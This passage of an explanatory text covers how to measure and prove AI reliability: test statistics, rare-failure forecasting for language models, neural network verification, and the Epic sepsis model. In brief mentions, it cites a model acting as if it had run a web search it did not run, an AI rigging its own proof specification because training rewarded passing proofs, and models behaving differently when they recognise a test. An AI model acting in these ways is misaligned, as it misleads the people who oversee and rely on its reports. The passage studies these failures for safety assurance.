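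A car that avoids most serious crashes probably also avoids most deaths, but the percentage reduction could differ between the two. Waymo's improvement varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. If deaths came mainly from rear-end crashes, they would fall less than serious injuries overall.

Gaps in the records could bias the comparison in either direction. Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports and counts a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, which could make its total too low. It also doesn't correct for serious crashes by human drivers that nobody reported to the police, which could make the human rate too low.

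### When 30,000 tests count for fewer

The zero-failure bound assumes that tests are independent. Suppose the shop's team writes 300 different claims and has a language model reword each one 100 times. It now has 30,000 tests, but if the agent handles one version of a claim correctly, it will probably handle most of the others correctly too. Statisticians call such a group of related tests a cluster, and estimate how many independent tests the whole set is worth:

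effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of tests in each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a cluster, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

| Correlation *ρ* | Effective number of tests | Failure rate excluded if all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | about 2,750 | about 1 in 900 |
| 0.5 | about 590 | about 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

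The formula is only approximate for rare failures. If every test passes, the results don't vary, so the team can't estimate *ρ* from them. The team then has to use a value of *ρ* from earlier tests that included failures or, more cautiously, count only the 300 original claims.

Pai gives an example in which the correlation matters a great deal. A proposed aircraft system looks for "No Entry" signs on the ground in 12 successive camera images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least 6. If the system misses the sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, it fails to confirm the sign about once in 20,000 times. If all 12 images succeed or fail together, it fails once in 10. Pai uses the independent model to set requirements but warns engineers not to use it to verify them, because successive video images are closely related. One of the calculations calls for at least 26,393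 independent samples, which a team could not get by cutting a few long videos into frames.

The tests must also match real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, so a failure rate applies only to a system in a particular setting. If 10% of real claims involve gifts and none of the test claims do, even a million tests without a failure leave the failure rate on gifts unknown.

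A change to the agent weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures can rule this out. Strictly, the shop should restart its count whenever it changes the prompt or the supplier changes the model. Waymo's mileage also spans years of software changes, so it is evidence about a series of systems rather than the one now on the road.

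Finally, the grader, whether a person or a program, has to mark the tests correctly. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the shop needs 37,500 clean results instead of 30,000. But if the grader always misses a certain type of failure, such as a payment of the right amount to the wrong person, no number of tests will reveal it. False alarms are less dangerous, although staff have to check each one.

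### Counting evidence from before the test

The bound doesn't use what the shop knew before testing. A Bayesian argument can include that knowledge in a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and then update the prior with the test results. If the shop starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, it still needs about 30,000 clean tests. After those tests, the probability that the next 30,000 claims will all be free of failures is only about one half.

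A more favourable prior can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the shop has good reason to believe there is a 90% chance that the agent practically never fails and a 10% chance that it fails at least once in 10,000 claims. About 7,500 clean tests would lower the 10% to 5%. If the shop thought the two possibilities equally likely, it would need about 29,400 clean tests to reach the same 5%.

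The saving depends on having good reasons for the 90%, and the design process of a learned system provides few. A record from an earlier version helps only if the new one behaves similarly. The argument behind the prior can also be wrong. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) says that intensive analyses claiming accidents are improbable enough are "so often wrong". If an analysis supports a failure rate of one in a billion, but has a 1% chance of being wrong and the true rate would then be 1 in 1,000, the overall chance of failure on a task is about 1 in 100,000, almost all of it due to the possible mistake.

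### Looking where failures are likely

A team can find failures much faster if it searches for them, for example by writing difficult claims and varying those that nearly fool the agent. This is a good way to find faults that need fixing, but it doesn't show how often they will occur. If testers find 40 failures in 500 attempts, the 8% rate depends as much on their skill as on the agent. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) add in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that testers who search this way can find failures too rare ever to happen in use, and can miss others by looking in the wrong place.

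Importance sampling estimates a failure rate by testing the cases suspected of causing trouble more often than they occur in real use, then giving failures in those cases less weight to compensate. Suppose claims about late gifts make up 1% of real claims, and the shop devotes 5,000 of its 10,000 tests to them. If 10 of those 5,000 fail, the failure rate on late gifts is about 0.2%, and such failures occur in about 1 in 50,000 of all claims. A plain sample of 10,000 would have included about 100 late gifts and probably no failures among them.

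The method depends on knowing where the failures are. Even if the other 5,000 tests all pass, ordinary claims could still fail at a rate of up to about 0.06%, which would produce up to 30 times as many failures as late gifts do.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses software to learn which inputs are prone to failure and concentrates the tests on them. It reports estimates with a standard error of about 1% of the estimated rate, for models that fail on roughly 0.01% to 0.1% of inputs. Plain sampling would need about 100 million tests to reach that precision at a failure rate of 0.01%.

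The same idea works for a single question that a model usually answers safely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew answers from a variant of the model that misbehaves more often, then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than if they had repeatedly asked the original model. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm, so a shop that rents its model could not use it without help from the provider.

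Their results also show that testing one answer per question can miss rare failures. When Angell and colleagues took only the most likely answer to each of 313 harmful questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per question, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%. The worst of 25 ordinary rewordings of one question also raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. Rewordings are therefore worth testing, even though they don't count as independent cases.

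Another method splits a rare event into a series of more likely steps. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and so on for four steps, the most extreme answers have a probability of 1 in 10,000. The team can estimate each 10% from a modest sample if it can generate new prompts that already meet the previous step. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of excessively long answers. They drew their prompts from an artificial distribution and caution that the probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards failure, as answer length does. It may not work for failures such as a payment to the wrong customer, which can happen without any near misses.

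### Forecasting from the worst results of a small test

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in testing. For each test question, they measured the probability *q* that the model would produce a given harmful output. A question with *q* = 2% usually gets a safe answer, but it is closer to failure than one with *q* = 0.001%. They converted each *q* to a score, −ln(−ln *q*), which rises with *q*. They then plotted each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of questions that scored at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that these points will often lie near a straight line. By extending the line, they could use a test of 1,000 questions to forecast the highest *q* in a set of 100,000.

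The forecasts were useful but erratic. In the main test on requests for dangerous information, 72% of forecasts for the worst question were within a factor of ten of the measured probability, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The remaining 28% must therefore have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Because many of the probabilities were tiny, the average error in absolute terms was below two percentage points. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

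Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and drew the test and deployment questions from the same source. A follow-up by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that forecasts were less accurate on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast for the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the larger set had only about eight times as many prompts as the test set.

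They trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight beyond the test data and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst results. If late gifts confuse the refund agent but appear in only 1 in 50,000 claims, a test of 1,000 will probably contain none, and the line will describe only the other claims. No forecasting method can fix this if the agent's results on common claims carry no information about late gifts. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that its worst results follow the line more closely. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60, but a developer would still need training examples of the rare kind of input.

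In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI tested forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave in real use. The researchers had the new model write the next reply in conversations that users had held with an earlier model, then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with those after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live service, which engineers may be able to correct.

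A naive forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, was more accurate than the simulation for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. For the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by at least half, the simulation was more accurate in 8. Because the simulation counts failures directly, it also needs a very large number of conversations to detect rare ones. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing among a million replayed ones. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, OpenAI would have to replay about 30 million.

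## What can be proved about a neural network

However many conversations a company replays, it tests only the inputs they contain. A proof can cover every input in a set, even an infinite one, without running the network on each. The claim to be proved has the form

for every input *x* in the set *X*, the output *f*(*x*) has the property *P*.

For a network that detects damage in photographs, the set *X* could be every picture that differs from a certain photograph by at most one brightness step out of 255 at each pixel, and the property *P* could be that the network still outputs "cracked". A verification tool will prove that *P* holds for every input in *X*, find a counterexample, or run out of time.

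### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, *x*1 and *x*2, each between 0 and 1, and the output

*y* = ReLU(*x*1 − *x*2) + ReLU(*x*2 − *x*1)

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Engineers call it active in the first case and inactive in the second. Suppose we want to prove that *y* is never more than 1.5.

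The simplest method calculates a range for each step. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1, and *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is sound, meaning that *y* cannot fall outside it, but it is too loose to prove the property. The method treats the two ReLUs as if both could return 1 at once, which is impossible because they depend on the same inputs.

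Splitting the problem into cases solves this. If *x*1 is at least as large as *x*2, the second ReLU returns 0 and *y* = *x*1 − *x*2, which is at most 1. If *x*2 is larger, the first ReLU returns 0 and *y* is again at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so *y* never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

Verification tools use branch-and-bound. The tool calculates a bound on the network's output for the whole set of inputs. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the tool splits the set, calculates a tighter bound for each part, and drops the parts where the property is proved. It keeps splitting the others until none are left or it finds a counterexample. In the worst case, a network with *n* ReLUs needs 2^*n* cases, so tighter bounds can save a great deal of computation.

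One improvement is to bound each ReLU with a straight line instead of a fixed number. For any *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2. Adding the two lines gives

*y* ≤ (*x*1 − *x*2 + 1)/2 + (*x*2 − *x*1 + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, which proves the property without splitting. In larger networks, the errors from many such lines add up, so tools combine the lines with branch-and-bound.

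### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a problem for certified aircraft computers, so engineers replaced the table with 45 small networks that together took up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores each of five possible instructions.

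Trying every combination of 300 ReLUs, each either active or inactive, would mean checking about 2 × 10^90 cases. Katz and colleagues extended a standard method for solving linear equations and inequalities to allow temporary violations of the ReLU rule and repair them later. The extended method split a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after several repairs had failed. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

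Researchers proved that 42 neural networks never advise an aircraft to stay on course under certain conditions when another aircraft is directly ahead. They proved a different property for 41 of 45 networks, taking an average of 2.7 hours per proof, and the verification tool ran out of time on the other four.

One counterexample was an input for which a network's output contradicted the original table, so the engineers planned to retrain that network. The tool also found that 35 of 36 networks violated another property, that "stay on course" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The team later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice. The tool found real violations of the specification, but people still had to decide whether the network or the specification was wrong.

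Researchers compare verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 teams with 13 tools in July 2026. Three of these tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and needed only a few seconds for many of them.

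The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses straight-line bounds and branch-and-bound. In the main part of the competition, it proved the property or found a counterexample for 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%).

| Networks | Parameters (weights) in each | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Image recognition (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
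| Image recognition (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80%, all counterexamples |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62% |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG16 problems change only a few pixels, so most of the network's ReLUs can vary only slightly. The transformers are much smaller but harder to verify, because they multiply values together and use functions more complicated than ReLU. Today's language models are also transformers, and one with 70 billion parameters would be almost a million times larger than those in the competition, which had only two or three layers.

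The sentence classifiers come closest to the refund agent's work. One detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a point described by 30 numbers. Rewording a sentence in many ways gives a set of points, and the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains them. The top tools proved that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in 418 of these boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A proof covers only the classifier. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence.

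### When the verifier is wrong

Verification tools can have faults too. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such results, partly because of a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one.

The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A false claim of proof is harder to expose because someone has to find a counterexample that the tool missed. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, and α,β-CROWN reported 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal false proofs. ACT made ten errors on other benchmarks, so its lead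 here is somewhat suspect.

Two other benchmarks address this by including problems whose answers the designers know in advance. Ladner and colleagues also want to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. A company that relies on such a proof would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the tool.

### How hard the problem is in theory

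Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a short hint is enough to check a "yes" answer quickly. Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, and the hint is a list of which ReLUs are active. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, so standard methods can quickly find a counterexample that fits the list or rule one out.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, use this argument to repair a gap in the *Reluplex* proof. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as the hint, without showing that it could be written in a reasonable number of digits. The new argument also implies that if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, verification time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size (polynomial time).

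NP-complete problems are also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. To show this for verification, the proof turns 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a network. In 3-SAT, each clause contains three variables or their opposites, and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A clause with the values *q*1, *q*2 and *q*3 becomes

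1 − ReLU(1 − *q*1 − *q*2 − *q*3)

This equals 1 if at least one value is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all the clauses, so its output reaches the number of clauses only if every clause is true.

However, each input must be either 0 or 1, and the ReLUs that Katz and colleagues first added to ensure this let through values such as one half. Sälzer and Lange instead require ReLU(½ − *x*) + ReLU(*x* − ½) to equal ½, which is true only when *x* is 0 or 1. This is the small network from the worked example with one input fixed at ½. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of their paper, shows that verification is also in NP for other activation functions made of straight pieces.

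None of this proves that verification must take exponential time. Nobody has shown that NP-complete problems lack fast solutions, and in October 2026 two papers, from OpenAI and Anthropic, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) reports that 3-SAT with *n* variables and a proportional number of clauses can be solved in time 2^O(*n*/√log *n*). It also reports that the new algorithms lead to methods for the other problems in NP that are subexponential in the time needed to check a hint. For a network, checking the hint usually takes many more steps than there are ReLUs, so trying every pattern of ReLUs could still be quicker than these methods.

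The discovery has not made verification tools faster. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the new algorithm is not polynomial, so whether P equals NP remains open. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) adds that an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990 is still plausible. If it is true, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT even in time 2^(*n*^0.99).

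### Randomized smoothing

For networks too large for these tools, randomized smoothing offers a statistical certificate instead of a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. It works with any network design because it uses only the network's answers.

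Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and the network answers "cracked" for a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, where *p* is more than half. A change to the original picture shifts the centre of the noise. A shift of size *r* can lower that share, in the worst case, to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*σ*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below *z*. "Cracked" is therefore certain to remain the most common answer as long as

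*r* < *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Testers can't try every noisy copy, so they must estimate *p* from a sample. If all 1,000 copies in a sample give "cracked", the zero-failure bound puts *p* at 99.7% or more, with 95% confidence. With brightness values from 0 to 1 and *σ* = 0.5, the certified distance is then 1.37. Running 30,000 copies with the same result would extend it only to 1.86.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so a distance of 1.37 spread evenly over them changes each by less than one brightness step out of 255. The same distance concentrated in one value could turn it from black to white. The certificate covers the most common answer over all possible noisy copies, not the original network's answer, and heavy noise can make the system less accurate. Each decision also takes a thousand or more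 runs, which would be practical for a small photo-checker but would require a lot of computing for a large language model.

### Why a proved property may not be enough

The damage network could pass every test of this kind and still give wrong answers, because these proofs and certificates establish only that its answer stays the same when a picture changes slightly. "The picture shows a cracked table" has no formal definition that a tool could check. The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* says that formal verification often cannot handle such semantic properties. It also notes that researchers usually study small numerical changes to every pixel, while real cameras must work in rain and fog.

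Good conduct is even harder to specify, and there is no agreed formula for "the agent does not deceive the customer". A developer could prove that the agent never writes one particular false sentence, but deception also depends on what the agent has evidence for, what the customer will understand, and what the agent leaves out. Shaw advises engineers not to assume that formal specifications "can capture everything you care about".

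Proofs also take the network's input as given. If a faulty radar reports an aircraft 10 kilometres away when it is one kilometre away, a verified ACAS Xu network gives the advice its specification requires for 10 kilometres. Zheng and colleagues argue that a proof about a model provides practical assurance only once engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system and to assumptions about the system's environment.

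Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. A property that holds in exact arithmetic by a margin of 0.00001 can therefore fail on the chip that runs the network. *Reluplex* itself used rounded arithmetic for speed. It measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but the paper acknowledges that this did not guarantee soundness.

As a compromise, VNN-COMP 2026 required the input of a counterexample to meet the specification exactly but allowed a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output. If the output violates the property only within that tolerance, the tool still gets full points, but its answer does not count as evidence against another tool's proof. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers to the same problem without either losing points. For a safety-critical system, it would be better to require a margin larger than any plausible rounding error.

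### Proving the code around the model

Developers can often get a stronger guarantee by leaving the model unproved and verifying the conventional code that carries out its requests. Suppose the furniture shop wants to be sure that the refunds on an order never add up to more than its price. A payment tool that compares each request with the price is not enough, since an agent could request $400 twice on a $620 order. The tool has to keep a running total and pay an amount *x* only if

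*x* > 0 and *total* + *x* ≤ *price*

The proof takes two steps. Before the first refund, the total is 0, which is within the price. If the total is within the price before a request, it stays within the price afterwards, because the tool either refuses the request, which leaves the total unchanged, or pays an amount that passed the check. The rule therefore holds after any number of requests, whatever the model writes. The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it remains valid when the supplier changes the model.

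The proof assumes that the software performs the check and the payment as one indivisible step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both read a total of $0 and both succeed. The proof also assumes that every refund goes through the tool, so it fails if the agent can persuade an employee to pay by hand. The rule doesn't restrict who gets the money, so the shop would need a second rule that refunds go only to the card that paid for the order.

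A robot or a car cannot always stay safe by refusing an action. Zheng and colleagues recommend a design called Simplex, in which a learned controller drives while a monitor watches, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when the monitor detects danger. Suppose the safe controller of a car just brakes. At speed *v*, with a delay *t* before braking and a deceleration *b*, the car needs a distance of

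*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *b*)

to stop. At 20 metres per second, with half a second's delay and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, this is about 39 metres. The monitor must therefore hand over control while an obstacle is still farther away than that. On a wet road where the car can manage only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 60 metres. The proof that the car stops in time is simple algebra, but somebody has to measure the road surface, and the sensors have to notice the obstacle early enough. *Science of Safe AI* lists the lack of ground truth during operation as the main limitation of runtime monitoring.

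### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to much more powerful AI, using systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may also be a bound on a probability, such as a chance of harm below one in a million. The proposal includes several levels of ambition for each part. Its main argument is that tests alone cannot provide enough assurance when a single failure could be catastrophic.

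Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and holds for the physical world only as far as the symbols match it. Engineers can describe a payment tool almost completely, but to prove that a DNA-making machine will never produce anything harmful, they would need to predict what an arbitrary sequence does in a human body. Dickson argued that nobody has models or measurements detailed enough for this, and that advanced AI is unlikely to provide them soon. He also argued that a guarantee about a physical device would need repeated inspections, because the device can change after the proof is finished.

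Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the guarantees were always meant to be relative to a world model. The model can include uncertainty, make cautious assumptions, and cover a limited task instead of the whole world. In the braking example, engineers could assume the worst road surface the car is allowed to drive on. The proof would then hold on every better surface, though the car would keep a longer distance than it usually needs.

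The two sides agree that a proof cannot validate its own world model, but they disagree about whether people can build good enough models for the dangers that matter most. Ammann's reply is convincing for braking, payments and other tasks in which a few measurable quantities determine the outcome. For biology or human persuasion, Dickson's argument is stronger so far. A cautious model of persuasion would have to assume that almost any message might do harm, so a system that satisfied it could hardly say anything.

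### When AI writes the proof

Cost used to be the main reason not to prove software correct. The best-known example of such a proof covers seL4, the core of an operating system. Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that verifying about 8,700 lines of code had taken around 20 person-years, which few companies could justify for a refund tool.

AI can now do much of this work. It writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program called a proof checker tests every step against a small set of logical rules. If a step fails, the AI reads the error message and tries again. A proof that passes is valid for the exact statement in the file, even if its author is unreliable.

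The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows why the exact statement being proved matters. OpenAI's AI found the algorithm, and Lean confirmed the proof. Root.cz reports that the formal version establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the published paper. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, but readers could find the difference only by comparing the two statements.

AI can also build the verification tools. Vibecheck, which came second in VNN-COMP 2026 with 3,108 solved problems and no recorded errors, took two months to build with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It beat tools that research groups had developed for years, but it did not make large language models verifiable. Easier programming helps most where the mathematics is already manageable, as it is for the code around a model.

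As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification. A refund tool that never pays anyone satisfies the rule that refunds must not exceed the price. An AI that writes both the program and the specification could also include an assumption that is never true, such as that an order's price is negative, and prove anything about such orders. This could happen by accident, or because its training rewarded it for proofs that pass. Zheng and colleagues recommend checking AI-generated specifications for contradictions, tracing them to the system's requirements, and comparing them with how the system behaves.

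The shop should therefore have its own staff approve the specification, and should prevent the AI from editing it during the proof. It could also ask a second AI to write the worst program that still satisfies the specification. If that program refuses every refund, the shop needs to add a rule that approved refunds must be paid. If it pays them only after ten years, the rule needs a deadline.

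## Whether test results hold in real use

A proof about the payment tool holds whatever a customer writes, but most of what the furniture shop knows about its refund agent comes from tests. The shop needs those results to hold for real customers too. When researchers checked a program already in use on US hospital wards, they found that its test results had carried over poorly.

### The Epic sepsis model

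Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes for 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of their 38,455 hospital stays, or about 7%. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. It therefore flagged roughly 6,900 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false.

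The usual measure of accuracy for such models is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

Part of the gap came from the test oracle. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a team member who said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor may also have contributed. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that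 rises afterwards looks accurate in old records but gives the doctor no new information.

Results also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the model with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic switched to a clinical definition of sepsis and that the new model trains on local records. The 2026 study followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems just after they changed versions. The first version kept running in the background, and its AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 were lower than the second version's at every site.

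| Health system | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUC of version 2 | Score threshold that finds 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have detected fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during a hospital stay, which would explain why it did best where most cases began in the emergency department. They excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The study did not measure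 whether the alerts save lives.

In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### How a change in the data changes the error rate

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. Let *x* be an input, such as a refund claim, and *y* the right answer. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) define covariate shift as a change in *p*(*x*), the frequency of each kind of input, while *p*(*y*|*x*), the chance that each answer is right for a given input, stays the same. An example is a camera system trained on daytime pictures and then used at night.

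Suppose the refund agent decides 0.2% of ordinary claims wrongly and 5% of claims about gifts. If gifts make up 2% of the test claims, the overall error rate in the test is

0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.3%

If gifts make up 20% of claims in late December, the rate becomes

0.80 × 0.2% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.2%

The agent makes four times as many mistakes, even though it is no worse at either kind of claim. The shop could have forecast the increase by measuring the error rate for each kind and using those rates to calculate the overall error rate for the new mix of claims.

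It could not do the same if *p*(*y*|*x*) changed. Suppose a crushed corner on the box used to mean a broken table, but the workshop then adds padding that absorbs the blow. The photographs look the same, but the right answers have changed, so the old labelled claims are misleading.

Alerts can also become less reliable when the problem becomes less common. About 4% of the Michigan patients in the 2026 study had sepsis, and 13% of their alerts were correct. If sepsis became half as common and the model detected it just as well, only about 7% of alerts would be correct.

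### Models with equal scores that differ in use

Many different models can fit the same training data and score equally well on a test, yet treat unfamiliar inputs differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Arbitrary choices during training determine which of these models the developers get.

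They illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. At first, infections grow at a daily rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the number of people an infected person infects per day and *D* is the number of days that person stays infectious. With invented values of *β* = 0.5 and *D* = 4, the growth rate is 0.25. With *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 20, it is also 0.25, so early case counts cannot show which pair is right. The largest share of the population infected at one time is

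1 − (1 + ln *R*) / *R*, where *R* = *β* × *D*

This is 15% for the first pair and 53% for the second. Their fit to the first few weeks would give a hospital planner no basis for choosing between them.

The random seed, which sets a neural network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, is one of the arbitrary choices in training. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image recognition network that differed only in the seed. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs but differed much more in accuracy on pixelated ones. The team found a similar pattern in networks that detect eye disease when it tested them on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

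The shop could train several copies of its photo-checker and compare them on dark or blurred pictures before choosing one. It could also run two copies in daily use, as in differential testing, and send an employee any photo on which they disagree. But a comparison on dark pictures doesn't show how the copies handle other conditions.

### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a sepsis model, a language model can notice signs that it is being tested, such as an implausible customer name or a file that looks planted. A model's judgment that it is being tested, whether correct or not, is called evaluation awareness. It makes test results weaker evidence of how the model will behave in real use, because the model may act differently when it suspects a test.

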